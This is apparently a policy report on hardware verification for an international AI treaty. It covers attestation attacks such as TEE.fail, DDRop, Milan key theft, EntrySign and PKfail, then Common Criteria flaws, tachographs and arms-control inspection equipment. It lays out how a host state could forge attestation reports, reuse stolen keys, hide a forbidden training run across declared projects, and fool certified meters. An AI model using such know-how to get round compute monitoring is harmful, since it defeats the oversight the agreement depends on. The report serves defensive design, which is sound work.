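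Whoever has a chip's root secret can compute its key for every firmware version, including those that AMD releases later. A server with vulnerable 2021 firmware can therefore produce a valid report that it has the latest update. The joint body would see the right version number, a correct signature and a certificate from AMD. Requiring A to install another update would not help, since the forged reports would show that version too.

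The attacker needs full control of the server's software and the ability to replace its firmware, both of which AMD's security model accounts for. Shen and Qin used a commercially available processor and motherboard and no special laboratory equipment. In 2021, other researchers had extracted such secrets from three generations of AMD processors, including Milan, but that required physical tampering.

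AMD acknowledged the first part of the attack, in which an attacker runs code on the security processor, and issued a security brief. In April 2026 it said that the second part, in which the attacker takes the root secret, required no action because the attacker must first exploit an older vulnerability that AMD had already disclosed. That reply misses the purpose of the redesign, which introduced separate keys for each firmware version so that a flaw in old firmware would not compromise reports about new firmware. On Milan, a flaw in old firmware still compromises those reports.

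The older flaw is in permanent code, which cannot be changed after manufacture. For future designs, Shen and Qin recommend locking the stored secret against alteration and auditing the permanent code more rigorously. Another option is to derive each key from a measurement of the firmware's contents instead of its version number, so that altered firmware gets the wrong key. This would be less flexible, because AMD could no longer issue several releases under one version number and newer firmware could not produce the keys of older versions.

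### Failures in the vendor's signing process

None of these attacks forges the vendor's signature. If an attacker can forge it, the chip will accept the attacker's software as the vendor's.

Google researchers found a flaw in how AMD processors check updates to microcode, the low-level code that controls how a processor carries out instructions. A timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk dates the finding to February 2025. AMD's signature check relied on an insecure hash, so an attacker without AMD's signing key could create an update that the processor would load, even with SEV-SNP in use. Shen and Qin describe the result, known as EntrySign, as a complete subversion of the root of trust for microcode. AMD issued updates with higher version numbers so that verifiers could identify repaired machines, but this works only if the reported version number is accurate.

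In PKfail, which the firmware security company Binarly disclosed in July 2024, a Secure Boot master key leaked. Secure Boot is the standard start-up check on personal computers and many servers, and its master key controls which start-up software a machine will accept. American Megatrends International, a firmware supplier, gave computer makers sample firmware containing a test key whose certificate was marked "DO NOT TRUST". Each maker should have replaced it with its own key, but several large ones did not, and they sold hundreds of models with test keys over about 12 years. The private half of one of these keys appeared on a public website.

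An attacker could get the key for free and, with administrator access to an affected machine, use it to approve malicious start-up software while Secure Boot still appeared to be on. PKfail did not expose any attestation keys. A verifier could have rejected the machine by examining its master key, but would have accepted it if it checked only whether Secure Boot was on. To fix the problem, makers had to issue new firmware with a proper key for each model, and owners had to install it.

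PKfail happened because nobody at several companies checked a label for years, and it required no clever attack. An outside evaluation might have caught the mistake, although formally certified security chips have also had serious flaws. The comparable event for the joint body would be a leak of the key that signs an accelerator's firmware, which would let A install a false meter on all 10,000 chips without opening any of them.

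### One stolen key and many false machines

Intel and AMD give each processor its own attestation secret, so extracting one does not reveal the others. Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, nevertheless describes this kind of theft from Intel processors as "Break Once, Run Everywhere". A verifier who sees a valid signature cannot tell whether it came from the genuine processor or from another computer with a copy of the key. The random challenge does not help, because whoever holds the key can sign a new answer each time. A thousand false machines could present valid reports that trace back to a single stolen key. A stolen Intel key can also certify any number of new signing keys, so the false machines need not look alike.

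This continues until the vendor learns of the theft and revokes the key. TEE.fail disclosed its key theft publicly, but a state would keep its own theft secret, and its machine would still be rated up to date.

The damage from a stolen key depends on how carefully the verifier keeps track of processor identities. A cloud customer usually wants to know only whether a machine is genuine, but the joint body would have a register of A's hardware and could allow each processor's identity to appear only once. A stolen key could then stand in for only one declared machine, and A would have to extract hundreds of keys to hide a large training run.

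When every computer in a system holds the same secret, an attacker who breaks into one can compromise them all. Secret Network, a blockchain, gave all its validating computers the same master key. Chuang and colleagues extracted another key from one of these computers and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the whole network's confidential data. A monitoring system that put the same key in every copy of its reporting software would fail in the same way.

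An attack that works on one device can also work on every other device of the same model, but the attacker has to repeat it on each one. The table shows what one successful attack yields separately from what it takes to extend the attack to other devices.

| Failure | Result of one success | To affect another machine | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | A key that can sign for many false machines | Nothing, unless the verifier checks identities | Revoke the key; redesign memory encryption |
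| DDRop | False reports from one server | Another device and another visit | Remove the device; redesign memory encryption |
| Mior | False reports from one server | Altered firmware on that server | Firmware update |
| EPYC Milan | One chip's keys for all firmware versions | The same attack on that chip | Replace the processor |
| EntrySign | Microcode that every processor with the faulty check accepts | Loading the same microcode | Microcode and firmware updates |
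| PKfail | Control over start-up software on every model with the leaked key | Administrator access | New key on every machine |

The last two break whole product lines in the strictest sense, because the attacker prepares one forgery and reuses it. The Milan attack comes close, because although each chip has a different root secret, they all share the weakness. The attack also needs only software, so an owner with hundreds of Milan servers could automate it. Revocation works poorly at this scale, because if AMD withdrew every Milan certificate, the joint body would also lose its evidence from honest members' Milan servers.

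### Testing the physical exclusion against a host state

The vendors exclude physical attacks because they expect data centre operators to keep intruders out. Marketing does not always make this exclusion clear. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) criticises exaggerated promises and misconceptions among companies of all sizes that use the technology.

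The blockchain services in the TEE.fail study relied on the hardware for more than its vendors promised. Many let anyone join with a computer that passed attestation, wherever it was located, to avoid having to trust operators. One was BuilderNet, which helps to assemble transactions on the Ethereum blockchain and handles millions of dollars in value each month. Chuang and colleagues showed that a dishonest operator could extract its secrets and profit from advance knowledge of other people's transactions without being caught. An AI agreement would similarly use attestation to avoid having to trust the operator, which would be a state.

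De Meulemeester and colleagues list three ways someone might get access to install their device: data-centre insiders, tampering with equipment in transit, and legal compulsion. A could use all three, because it has authority over site staff, controls deliveries once they cross its border, and can order a private company to open its server rooms.

The cost would not deter it either. The 3,200 accelerators needed for a year-long forbidden run would fill 400 eight-GPU servers. The parts for one device per server, at $159 a device, would total $63,600, which is trivial compared with the price of the accelerators. The researchers say installation takes minutes. Ansari argues that a state could not economically attack thousands of chips one by one. This is true of attacks that take a chip apart in a laboratory, but not of attacks on the server around the chip.

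A would still face two obstacles. First, the published attacks falsify what the main processor reports, so a meter inside the accelerator that signed its own readings would still record the work, though no such meter is ready for use. Second, inspectors could find the devices in the servers, and a small random sample of servers would probably include one that contained a device.

Once A has extracted a key with TEE.fail, A can remove the equipment, close the case and go on using the key elsewhere. An inspector who opened the server a month later might see nothing unusual, unless a seal had recorded the earlier visit. TEE.fail is therefore a greater threat than DDRop to a system that depends on tamper evidence, even though DDRop gives the attacker more control over the machine.

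Cheap attacks also make it easier to use a stolen key to frame an honest host, and they give a guilty host an excuse. If genuine reports showed that A had carried out a forbidden training run, A could point to the published research and claim that its rival had forged them. The joint body would need other evidence to decide whether the reports were genuine.

### Changes to the design

The most direct remedy for DDRop is memory protection that ensures integrity and freshness. An older version of Intel's SGX, which protects individual programs on personal computers, had stronger protection of this kind. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel dropped it on servers to increase the amount of protected memory from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte.

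The usual method of detecting changes to memory takes more work as the memory grows. The processor arranges hashes or counters in a tree, in which each entry covers several entries below it, and keeps the top of the tree inside the chip. If someone changes the memory or restores an old copy, it no longer matches the top. If each entry covers eight others and the smallest blocks hold 64 bytes, 512 megabytes need 8 levels and 1 terabyte needs 12. Reading one block can require checking an entry at every level, which slows the machine. Encryption that produces different output each time the same data are stored would address TEE.fail, but it also needs extra information for each block. Chuang and colleagues consider strong protection for large memories an open research problem.

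A monitor might not need to wait for a solution. Training a large model takes far more than 512 megabytes, but a program that collects meter readings and signs a daily log could fit in that space. The joint body could run it on a small, separate processor with full memory protection, which would secure the log but not the training work it describes.

Physical barriers are another remedy. The H100's memory is inside the same package as the processor, so an attacker cannot reach the connection between them just by opening the server. AMD is building protection against physical attack into the back of its silicon, according to *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026). Protecting the silicon would not have stopped TEE.fail or DDRop, which both attack connections outside the processor. A sealed enclosure around the whole server could protect those connections if A's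 technicians could not open it unnoticed.

After TEE.fail, several blockchain services began to check that a processor was in a secure cloud data centre, or to accept only specific processors that they knew to be in one. The joint body could also keep a list of accepted processors, so that a key stolen from a processor elsewhere would not be accepted as one of A's. But it could not assume that the listed processors were physically secure, because they would be in buildings that belong to A.

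Vendors and the joint body should also be able to revoke a key quickly, within hours if possible. Even so, revocation would come too late if a theft went unnoticed for the 116 days of a run on all of A's accelerators. Replacing keys routinely would limit how long a stolen key stays usable, but this only works for keys that software can change, not for secrets burned into the chip at the factory.

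The last lesson is to avoid relying on a single root of trust. Intel's two attestation systems both depended on a single key in each machine, so TEE.fail broke both. Using processors from different vendors would help against some attacks. XCA notes that Staleus, a relative of Mior, does not apply to Intel's TDX, because Intel does not use a separate security processor as its root of trust. But DDRop works against both Intel and AMD, since both omitted freshness checks so that they could protect larger memories. A joint body that accepted a log only when an Intel server and an AMD server agreed on it would have had little extra protection against that attack. It would need a second source of evidence that does not pass through server memory, such as a power meter outside the building.

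## What Common Criteria certification can and cannot assure

The joint body could not examine every chip design and firmware release itself, and vendors would be reluctant to hand them over. Governments that buy security products have a similar problem, and many rely on certification. Under Common Criteria, an international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) in use since around 2000, a laboratory evaluates a product's security and a national scheme certifies the result. Bank cards, electronic passports and the security chips in many computers go through this process.

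An AI agreement could require a Common Criteria certificate for every chip, sensor and program in the monitoring system. Evaluators should catch careless mistakes like PKfail, where computer makers sold machines with a test key. But evaluators have missed some flaws across dozens of evaluations at the highest levels.

### From the vendor's claims to a certificate

Suppose the vendor in state B wants to certify a small signing chip that would hold a private key in A's data centre and sign the daily logs. The vendor starts with a security target, a document that describes the product, the threats it should resist, the conditions it relies on and the security functions it provides. The laboratory evaluates the product only against these claims, which may cover the whole product or one part of it. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) requires the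 certificate or its accompanying report to specify which.

The vendor can write the claims itself or adopt a protection profile, a standard set of requirements for one type of product, such as a passport chip or a payment terminal. A profile makes it harder for a vendor to leave out an inconvenient threat. But if the profile omits a threat, every product that follows it may have the same gap.

An evaluation assurance level (EAL), from 1 to 7, determines how much evidence the vendor must supply and how closely the laboratory examines it. At EAL1 the laboratory mainly tests whether the product works as its documents describe. At EAL4 it also studies the design and some of the source code, and EAL7 requires mathematical verification of the design. A higher level means a more thorough check of the vendor's claims, but those claims may be modest. *sec-certs* (Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues, 2023)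 cites a version of Microsoft Windows that reached EAL4 on the assumption that its users were well managed and not hostile.

A separate rating, AVA_VAN, runs from 1 to 5 and describes how capable an attacker the product should withstand. Evaluators score each possible attack by adding points for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires. On the general scale in version 3.1 of the standard's evaluation methodology, extracting the signing chip's key would score 24 if it took an expert (6 points) up to a month (4) with specialised equipment (4), public information (0) and access that is difficult to get (10). A weakness that scores 20 to 24 limits the product to AVA_VAN 4 at most, because AVA_VAN 5 requires at least 25.

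A host state owns the building, so gaining access would add no points to the attack's score. The same attack would then score 14, and the chip would qualify only for AVA_VAN 3. A rating that assumes an ordinary customer's premises could therefore overstate how well the chip would resist A.

The top rating, AVA_VAN 5, also covers attacks only up to a certain score. An attack that needs several kinds of experts (8 points) for more than six months (19) scores 27, which is above that limit, so a chip vulnerable to it can still hold the rating. A state could easily put together such a team. Smart cards have their own scale, but it works the same way.

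The vendor then chooses and pays an accredited laboratory. The laboratory receives design documents and, where necessary, source code. It tests the product, looks for weaknesses and writes a technical report, which a certification body reviews before issuing the certificate. The European rules do not let vendors assess themselves. Janovsky and colleagues say certification costs hundreds of thousands of dollars or more and takes months or even years.

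The public gets a certificate, a summary report and usually the security target. Laboratories generally keep their test methods and detailed results confidential, so a buyer cannot repeat the evaluation. The certificate applies only to one version of the product in a particular configuration. Under the European rules, the vendor must promise that the products it sells are strictly identical to the one the laboratory evaluated, and a certificate normally lasts at most five years.

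### Which governments accept a certificate

The Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) is the widest agreement under which states accept each other's certificates. The Common Criteria Portal's *Members of the CCRA* lists 36 states. Half of them, including the United States, Germany, France, India, Japan and South Korea, issue certificates, while the rest, including the United Kingdom, Israel and Ukraine, only recognise them. The total may have risen since, as new members were due to join at a ceremony in September 2026, according to the ICCC's *Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA) New Member Signing Ceremony (P10e)*.

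China is not on the list. Neither is Russia, nor Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made.

Many countries recognize certificates under the CCRA, but only at low assurance levels. The Common Criteria Portal's *Certified Products* explains that recognition normally stops at EAL2 and extends to EAL4 only for products that follow a profile developed by an international technical community. If the signing chip held an EAL6 certificate but followed no such profile, other members would have to recognize it only up to EAL2.

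Under an older agreement called SOG-IS, European states recognize certificates at higher levels for certain hardware. According to *International Agreements*, a page from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, France's certificates are recognized up to EAL7 for smart cards and similar devices, and for hardware devices with security boxes (protective enclosures). For other products, the limit is EAL4, according to BSI, the German agency.

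The EU has since created a common scheme, EUCC. National schemes in the EU have been unable to issue new certificates since the start of March 2026, according to *One year of EUCC* by the certification company atsec.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | Level recognised |
|---|---|---|
| CCRA | 36 listed states | EAL2, or up to EAL4 with an internationally developed profile |
| SOG-IS | European signatories | EAL4, or up to EAL7 for smart cards and security boxes |
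| EUCC | All EU member states | AVA_VAN 1–2 ("substantial") and 3–5 ("high") |

Under EUCC, AVA_VAN 4 and 5 ratings are mostly confined to the same two hardware areas and a few listed profiles. A laboratory that wanted to give either rating to a new kind of product, such as a meter for AI chips, would need the national authority to approve its method as an exception. Countries outside the EU can seek recognition through a treaty, but only if they have an independent public supervisor, an independent accreditation body and a way to report vulnerabilities. For the "high" level, they must also accept peer reviews.

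China's absence is more a problem of institutions than of technical standards. atsec's *Update on the IT security standards in China* describes the Chinese standard GB/T 18336 as identical to ISO/IEC 15408. Chinese companies can also get certificates abroad. For example, the sec-certs database lists a Datang Microelectronics smart card chip that the laboratory Brightsight evaluated for Norway's scheme at EAL5 and AVA_VAN 5. The two sides could therefore write requirements in the same technical language, although neither currently has to accept the other's certificates.

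China would have reason to be wary of joining the existing system. The US scheme belongs to the Department of Defense and has its address at Fort Meade, where the National Security Agency is based. Canada's scheme belongs to its signals intelligence agency, and Spain's to its National Intelligence Centre. These agencies have the expertise to find flaws but may also have an interest in using them. Western members would have the same worry about a certificate from a Chinese state body.

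Even some governments inside the CCRA have lost interest in certification. The UK said in a 2019 statement on the Common Criteria Portal's *News and Events* page that it had stopped issuing certificates because product evaluation was becoming less relevant to its wider cybersecurity work, and developers and buyers had shown limited demand.

### Flaws that evaluators missed

The clearest example concerns Infineon, a German company whose security chips are in passports, cars and computers. The chips can produce digital signatures with a common method called ECDSA, in which the chip generates a new secret number for each signature and performs a calculation on it. In Infineon's code library, the time taken by one step of this calculation depended on the secret number. Roche (2024), in *EUCLEAK*, measured the electromagnetic signals that a chip gave off while signing and used them to work out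 its private key.

An attacker would need the device for only a few minutes. Roche's analysis then took about a day. The equipment cost about €10,000, plus €30,000 for a better oscilloscope that was probably unnecessary. Anyone with the key can make a working copy of the device and, if the device is part of a monitoring system, could sign false logs that look genuine.

The flaw was in Infineon's chips for more than 14 years. During that time, the chips and the faulty code went through about 80 evaluations at AVA_VAN 4 or 5. If each evaluation had independently had even a 5 per cent chance of finding the flaw, the chance of all 80 missing it would have been only about 2 per cent (0.95^80). The evaluations were probably not independent, because they repeatedly covered the same library and European rules let laboratories reuse earlier results.

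The evaluators may also have wrongly believed that the calculation Infineon used, the extended Euclidean algorithm, was safe. Roche knew of no earlier attack of this kind on it and quotes other researchers who had considered it safe. The library disguised the secret number with a random value that was too small to protect it, but an evaluator looking for known attacks could have seen the disguise and moved on. Outsiders could not read the code, so Roche had to reconstruct it from measurements, with the help of a similar card on which he could choose the keys himself.

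ROCA, an earlier flaw in Infineon's code, was more dangerous because an attacker did not need the device. In 2017, Nemec and colleagues found that the code chose the numbers behind its RSA keys, another common type, from too small a set, so an attacker could calculate the private key from the public one. They estimated that the computing would cost up to about $80 for a 1,024-bit key and $40,000 for a 2,048-bit key.

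The affected products had high-level certificates. Infineon kept its method for choosing the numbers behind the keys secret, and researchers inferred the flaw from patterns in large numbers of public keys. The chips produced valid keys, so testing whether signatures worked would not have revealed the flaw. An evaluator with access to the code needed to check whether the method left enough possible keys, and evidently none did so successfully.

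Certification also did not make the affected products easy to trace. Janovsky and colleagues describe a notice that an Austrian company sent to EU members in June 2017. It named two certified products, but Estonia's identity cards used a different certified chip with the same library. The Estonian government did not learn that its cards were affected until September, shortly before elections in which people could vote online with them. It later suspended the keys on about 750,000 cards and replaced the keys by remote update.

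In TPM-FAIL (2019), Moghimi and colleagues found another timing flaw in ECDSA signatures, which affected products including a certified security chip from STMicroelectronics. Software on the same computer could eventually recover the chip's key by measuring how long it took to sign, so an attacker did not have to open the machine. Signing securely is part of the chip's purpose, so the certification's scope is unlikely to have excluded this flaw. Insufficient testing is a more plausible explanation for why certification missed it. The test records are confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether the laboratory measured signing times badly or not at all.

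A product can also fail when it combines certified parts incorrectly. Janovsky and colleagues describe Minerva, a related group of timing flaws that affected a certified smart card called Athena IDProtect. The card used a separately certified code library with two sets of functions, a secure set and a faster one with no protection against timing measurements. The card's designers probably used the faster set by mistake. The library's documentation described the difference accurately, but the evaluators of the finished card missed the error.

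A Cambridge study of the terminals on which shoppers enter their PINs showed the weakness of separate checks even more plainly. *Thinking Inside the Box* (Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson, 2008) examined two models widespread in Britain, the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. Both could detect many attempts to open them, and most of their individual protections worked as intended. But together these protections left the data connection between the card and the terminal poorly protected, and an attacker with basic skills could tap it cheaply to steal card details and PINs.

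Laboratories had evaluated the terminals under Common Criteria for the UK payments industry, but the British national scheme had not certified them, so it had published no report that outsiders could check. Drimer and colleagues blamed incentives as well as engineering. A vendor wants a quick pass and can look for the laboratory most likely to give it one, while customers and banks bear the cost of fraud.

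Other products pass because their vendors exclude the difficult threats. Janovsky and colleagues describe a network camera that was certified on the assumption that attackers could never connect a malicious device to the local network, so the laboratory probably did not test that route. Intel and AMD similarly exclude physical attacks on their protected environments. A certificate with that exclusion would be accurate, but A could still open the server and attack the hardware.

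### What the record shows across thousands of products

Janovsky and colleagues also studied the certification system as a whole. They collected 1,631 active and 3,725 archived certificates with their reports and security targets, extracted the important details automatically, and matched the products to entries in the US National Vulnerability Database. Two of the researchers checked a sample of the matches by hand and found that 89 per cent were correct.

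Researchers found known vulnerabilities in 362 certified products, about 7 per cent of the total. The real figure is probably higher, because the vulnerability database they used is incomplete and many products were not listed in it under a recognisable name. About 59 per cent of the vulnerabilities became public after certification. The most common types, such as programs writing beyond their allotted memory, were similar to those in open-source software.

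The researchers then tested whether products that met stricter requirements had fewer or less severe vulnerabilities. They used a rank correlation, in which 0 means no relationship and −1 means the stricter product always does better. A product's EAL had almost no relationship with its number of vulnerabilities (−0.02), but products with higher EALs tended to have lower average severity (−0.28).

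Six of the nine specific requirements examined also correlated with less severe vulnerabilities, with coefficients between −0.24 and −0.35. They were vulnerability assessment, independent testing, test coverage, the description of the product's functions, and two requirements on configuration management (keeping track of versions and components). The two configuration management requirements had the strongest correlations. Seven of the nine also correlated with fewer vulnerabilities, but only very weakly, at −0.08 or closer to zero.

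Janovsky and colleagues are generous in calling the severity results strong, because even a correlation of −0.35 accounts for only about 12 per cent of the variation in rank. The study also cannot show that the requirements caused the improvement, because products with higher ratings may be simpler, come from more careful companies or attract fewer researchers.

A more important limitation for a treaty is that the researchers left smart cards out of this analysis, because the industry rarely reports their flaws to the database. They found only two distinct vulnerabilities for the whole category, one of which was ROCA. The chips that would hold signing keys in a monitoring system are closely related to smart cards, so the figures are least informative about the equipment that the joint body would depend on most.

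Still, evaluation appears to make attacks harder. Roche found no weakness in the main part of Infineon's signature calculation before turning to the step that failed. The project took two years, with long breaks, and required physical access and specialist knowledge. Roche still recommends using an affected security key over having none. On its *Common Criteria* page, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security advises organisations to buy certified products because they reduce risk, but adds that a certificate is neither an endorsement nor a warranty.

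Two years of expert work is a substantial barrier when a company is guarding against thieves, but it would be a small research project for state A. The result would apply to every chip with the same code, and A could keep the discovery secret, whereas Roche reported it.

### Repair and recertification

Infineon had a working repair by 26 July 2024, 98 days after Roche contacted the company on 19 April. It offered him a repaired chip to test, but he declined because he could not have confirmed the change without the source code, and he left the check to the evaluation laboratory. That was reasonable, although the laboratories had missed the original flaw despite having access to the source code.

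When NinjaLab, Roche's company, published the attack in September, it knew of no evaluation that the repair had passed. By the end of the year, BSI had issued three new certificates for Infineon security chips with updated software, according to heise online's *EUCLEAK*. A BSI spokesperson said some other products could also be updated, but owners of the rest might have to manage the risk in other ways. Yubico, which makes the security keys on which Roche demonstrated the attack, had switched new keys to its own code library in May.

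The best argument for the certification system is that certification records already showed which chips used the library, and the process gave the company, the laboratory and the government agency an established way to work on the problem together. EU rules now require a vendor to analyse any suspected vulnerability in a certified product. If the flaw is exploitable and the vendor cannot repair it, the certification body must withdraw the certificate.

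But repairs are awkward because each certificate covers a fixed version. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) treats a change that resolves an exploitable vulnerability as a major change, which requires a new evaluation. Until that is finished, the joint body would have to choose between a certified version with a known flaw and a repaired version without a certificate. If it insisted on the certificate, A would have a known way to cheat. If it accepted any urgent update, a vendor could claim an emergency to install code that nobody outside the company had checked.

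Vendors can make smaller changes to a certified product without a full evaluation, but these updates have not always fixed known flaws promptly. Janovsky and colleagues examined 25 such updates to products with known vulnerabilities. One vendor left a vulnerable feature in its product and only revised the instructions so that users would keep it switched off. Another update fixed three flaws three years after the product was certified, although all three had been public before certification. Several vendors argued that a flaw was outside the certified part of the product, but gave their reasons only in a confidential report.

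### The tachograph, a certified monitor in a hostile vehicle

The closest precedent for AI monitoring is the tachograph, which, unlike most certified products, may need protection from its own owner. European law requires most heavy lorries and coaches to carry one. It records driving time, speed and distance so that inspectors can enforce limits on working hours. A driver who wants to finish a journey, or an employer who wants one driver to do the work of two, can benefit from a false record.

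The digital version, which became compulsory in new vehicles in 2006, has a monitoring chain much like the one in A's data centre. A sensor on the gearbox sends signals to a recording unit in the cab, which stores the data and writes them to the driver's smart card. Approved workshops install and calibrate the equipment, and inspectors read the records at the roadside or at company premises.

Ross Anderson, who co-wrote the PIN terminal study, analysed the plans in *On the Security of Digital Tachographs* (1998). He looked at 1,060 convictions of drivers and operators in Britain, where lorries still used paper charts. About 68 per cent of the offences involved no tampering with the equipment. In one common trick, two drivers met halfway along a route, exchanged lorries and put in new charts, so that each vehicle's record looked legal. Another 20 per cent of the offences involved interference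 with the power supply, cables or seals. Only 6 per cent involved tampering with the recording instrument.

Sophisticated electronic devices accounted for less than 1 per cent of convictions, but convictions reflect only the cheating that inspectors detected, and experts told Anderson that the devices were used much more widely. He predicted that digital tachographs would do little about the common procedural frauds and would encourage more technical ones. A paper chart also gave inspectors a continuous trace of the journey, and small irregularities in it could reveal a fraud that a tidy digital record might hide.

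Later EU rules support part of that prediction. A certified recorder will store false data, even if its signature is perfect, when someone deceives the sensor that feeds it. In 2009 the Commission adopted rules that, from October 2012, required recording units to compare the sensor's readings with a second, independent source of information about the vehicle's motion. The same rules dealt with magnetic interference, which could make a sensor miss the vehicle's movement.

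A 2014 law went further, requiring new vehicles from June 2019 to carry "smart" tachographs, which record positions from satellite navigation and let inspectors check some data by radio as a lorry drives past. The law forbids automatic fines based on these radio checks. Inspectors use them to decide which vehicles to stop, then examine the equipment in person. The law also requires governments to guard against conflicts of interest when workshops have ties to the transport companies whose tachographs they calibrate.

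Certification remains part of the system. The European Commission's 2025 list recommends separate protection profiles for the driver's card, the motion sensor, the recording unit and the external satellite receiver. It also includes a document clarifying the profile for the motion sensor, which is the part of the chain that the owner can most easily fool. Neither the list nor detected offences alone can show how much cheating continues.

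An independent power meter might do the job in A's data centre that the second motion source does in the lorry. A could do the equivalent of the drivers' exchange by splitting a forbidden training run among several declared projects, each with accurate records. A certified meter would not expose this, because every reading would be true. Analysts would have to compare records across projects and sites, just as inspectors had to compare the charts of two lorries.

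The EU has revised the system for years without abandoning it, which is an encouraging precedent for repair. But a transport inspector has legal authority to stop a lorry, whereas the joint body would need A's permission to enter the building. A also has far better laboratories than a haulage company.

### What a profile for AI monitoring would have to state

The European Commission's list includes protection profiles for security chips, payment terminals, tachographs and a general trusted execution environment, but none for AI accelerators or devices that measure computing work. Published proposals contain some of the material for such a profile, such as Ansari's attacker tiers and argument for tamper evidence, but they are not protection profiles themselves. The requirements below are therefore inferences from the failures above.

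A profile would first have to define which equipment it covers. If it covered only the signing chip, the vendor could obtain an excellent certificate that gave no assurance about the meter. The profile should cover the meter, its connection to the accelerator, the signing chip, the reporting software and any sensor whose readings the joint body relies on. If laboratories evaluate these parts separately, someone must also evaluate how they work together, because the PIN terminals and the Athena card failed in how their parts were combined.

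The profile would then name the attackers. It would have to treat A's staff as hostile and assume that they have unlimited access to the equipment and its power, cooling and network connections. It could not make the common assumption that a trustworthy administrator manages the product in a secure room. It should also treat the vendor as a possible attacker, although a Common Criteria evaluation depends heavily on documents and code that the vendor supplies. A laboratory can inspect a sample chip, but this does not prove that the 10,000 chips in A's building match it.

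Next come the security functions. For the running example, they would include at least the following:

- The meter counts operations within a stated margin of error, including when A chooses unusual workloads to confuse it.
- Each report identifies the device, its software version and the period it covers, so that A cannot omit or repeat a day unnoticed.
- Opening the equipment, cutting its power or disconnecting a sensor leaves a trace that inspectors can find later.
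- The equipment sends only the measurements that the members have agreed to disclose.
- Nobody can install new software without leaving a record that the joint body can check.

Laboratories would need a test for each of these. Requirements such as "resists tampering" and "accurately measures AI training" are too vague. A useful requirement might specify the largest error the meter may make over 30 days of work that an expert has designed to deceive it. According to Ansari, workload classification still lacks systematic tests of this kind, so a laboratory could not yet give it a meaningful pass.

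The strength of attack that the equipment must resist is harder to specify. AVA_VAN 5 would be a sensible minimum for the signing chip, with no points given for the difficulty of getting access to it. But the scale does not cover the strongest attacks a state could mount. The profile would have to describe state attacks separately, or allow for some succeeding and require that they leave evidence. Common Criteria can include tamper evidence as a security function, but a laboratory would need to test whether inspectors can recognise the traces on equipment that has been in use for years. Joint inspection of the equipment raises separate problems.

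The profile should also cover the product's whole life. Janovsky and colleagues recommend precise descriptions of what the laboratory evaluated, machine-readable lists of components, tests that others can repeat, and public explanations of how vendors handled each vulnerability. A component list would have helped Estonia learn earlier that its cards contained Infineon's faulty library. EU rules already require vendors to keep a specimen of each certified product for at least five years after its certificate ends. A joint body could keep its own specimens and compare them with chips inspectors choose at random from A's racks.

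The agreement itself would have to contain some of the most important rules, because a protection profile does not specify who pays the laboratory. The joint body could hire the laboratories from a common fund, so that a vendor could not choose the most lenient one. It could also require separate evaluations by laboratories that different members trust. Two laboratories that followed the same checklist might both have missed Infineon's timing flaw, so at least one should be free to depart from the checklist, with enough time and access to the source code to look for unpublished attacks.

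## Equipment that inspector and host must both trust

A certificate describes the sample that a laboratory examined, but the unit installed in A's data centre has passed through warehouses, customs and the hands of A's technicians, and could have been altered on the way. Arms controllers have faced the same problem since at least the 1990s, because a nuclear inspection needs a radiation detector that both countries trust, inside a building that only one of them controls.

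### Who touched it last

*Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems* (MacArthur, Hauck and Thron, 2012) describes the usual situation, in which a host declares that a closed container holds nuclear material from a weapon. The inspector wants to measure the material, but the full measurement could reveal secrets about the weapon. Engineers therefore surround the detector with an information barrier, a combination of hardware, software and procedures that releases only an agreed answer, such as whether the amount of plutonium is above a threshold.

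A barrier that hides secrets from the inspector also hides evidence of cheating, since a lamp that always turned green would look just as convincing. Each side therefore has its own check to make. Inspector's authentication is the inspecting side's check that the equipment reports truthfully. Host clearance is the host's check that it reveals only what was agreed. (Arms controllers call the second check certification, though it has nothing to do with Common Criteria.)

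Either check is easy on its own, but anyone who examines the equipment in private could also alter it. If the inspector examines it last, the host has to worry about a hidden transmitter, and if the host does, the inspector has to worry about a rigged result, so both will want to go last. It matters little who made or bought the device. Once one side has had a week alone with a power meter from an ordinary shop, the other has as much reason to distrust it as if the first side had supplied it.

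The two sides want much the same design, though. MacArthur and colleagues list simple modules, complete documentation, parts that anyone can inspect, and no "black boxes" that only one side understands. The host cares more that no secrets remain in the device when the power is off. The inspector cares more about seals, because the device is in the host's building. Reciprocity also restrains both sides, since this month's host is next month's inspector. This restraint would work between A and B, but less well in an agreement where only a few members have large data centres.

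### Choosing a unit at random

MacArthur and colleagues propose a way to satisfy both sides. The inspector and host design the equipment together, and the host clears several identical copies. The inspector then picks one copy at random for use and one or more others to take home and dismantle. The rest go into storage as spares under both parties' seals. Finally, the two sides test the chosen unit together and use it for the inspection.

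The host has cleared every copy, and nobody from the other side has been alone with the one in use. The inspector knows that the host could not predict which copy would be used and which would be dismantled. Suppose there are ten copies, the inspector dismantles three, and dismantling a copy always reveals any alteration. A host that altered all ten would be caught. If it altered only one, the inspector would have a 1 in 10 chance of choosing that one for use. However many copies the host altered, its chance of getting one into use unnoticed would be at most about 13 per cent.

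The method depends on custody of the equipment. The host must guard the copies from clearance until the inspection, and the inspector must watch the chosen unit from the moment it is selected. The inspector must also guard the units for dismantling on the journey home, because a swap on the way would make the examination worthless. Both sides hold the spares jointly, so that neither is ever alone with them. MacArthur and colleagues concede that these arrangements can become cumbersome and expensive, and that their practicalities are poorly understood.

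### The experience of Britain and Norway

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on equipment that inspector and host could both trust, in a project called the Trilateral Initiative. They developed a way to check plutonium from weapons behind an information barrier. According to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014), they did not resolve how one party could authenticate an instrument without making the others trust it less. The United States and Russia declared the project a success and ended it, and the negotiations that should have put it into practice never took place.

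Britain and Norway began a smaller project in 2007, the first of its kind between a state with nuclear weapons and one without. Their paper *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes an information barrier that they designed together and built once in each country. A detector measured gamma rays from a closed container, and an electronic unit compared them with the host's declaration. The unit showed a green or red light and then deleted the data.

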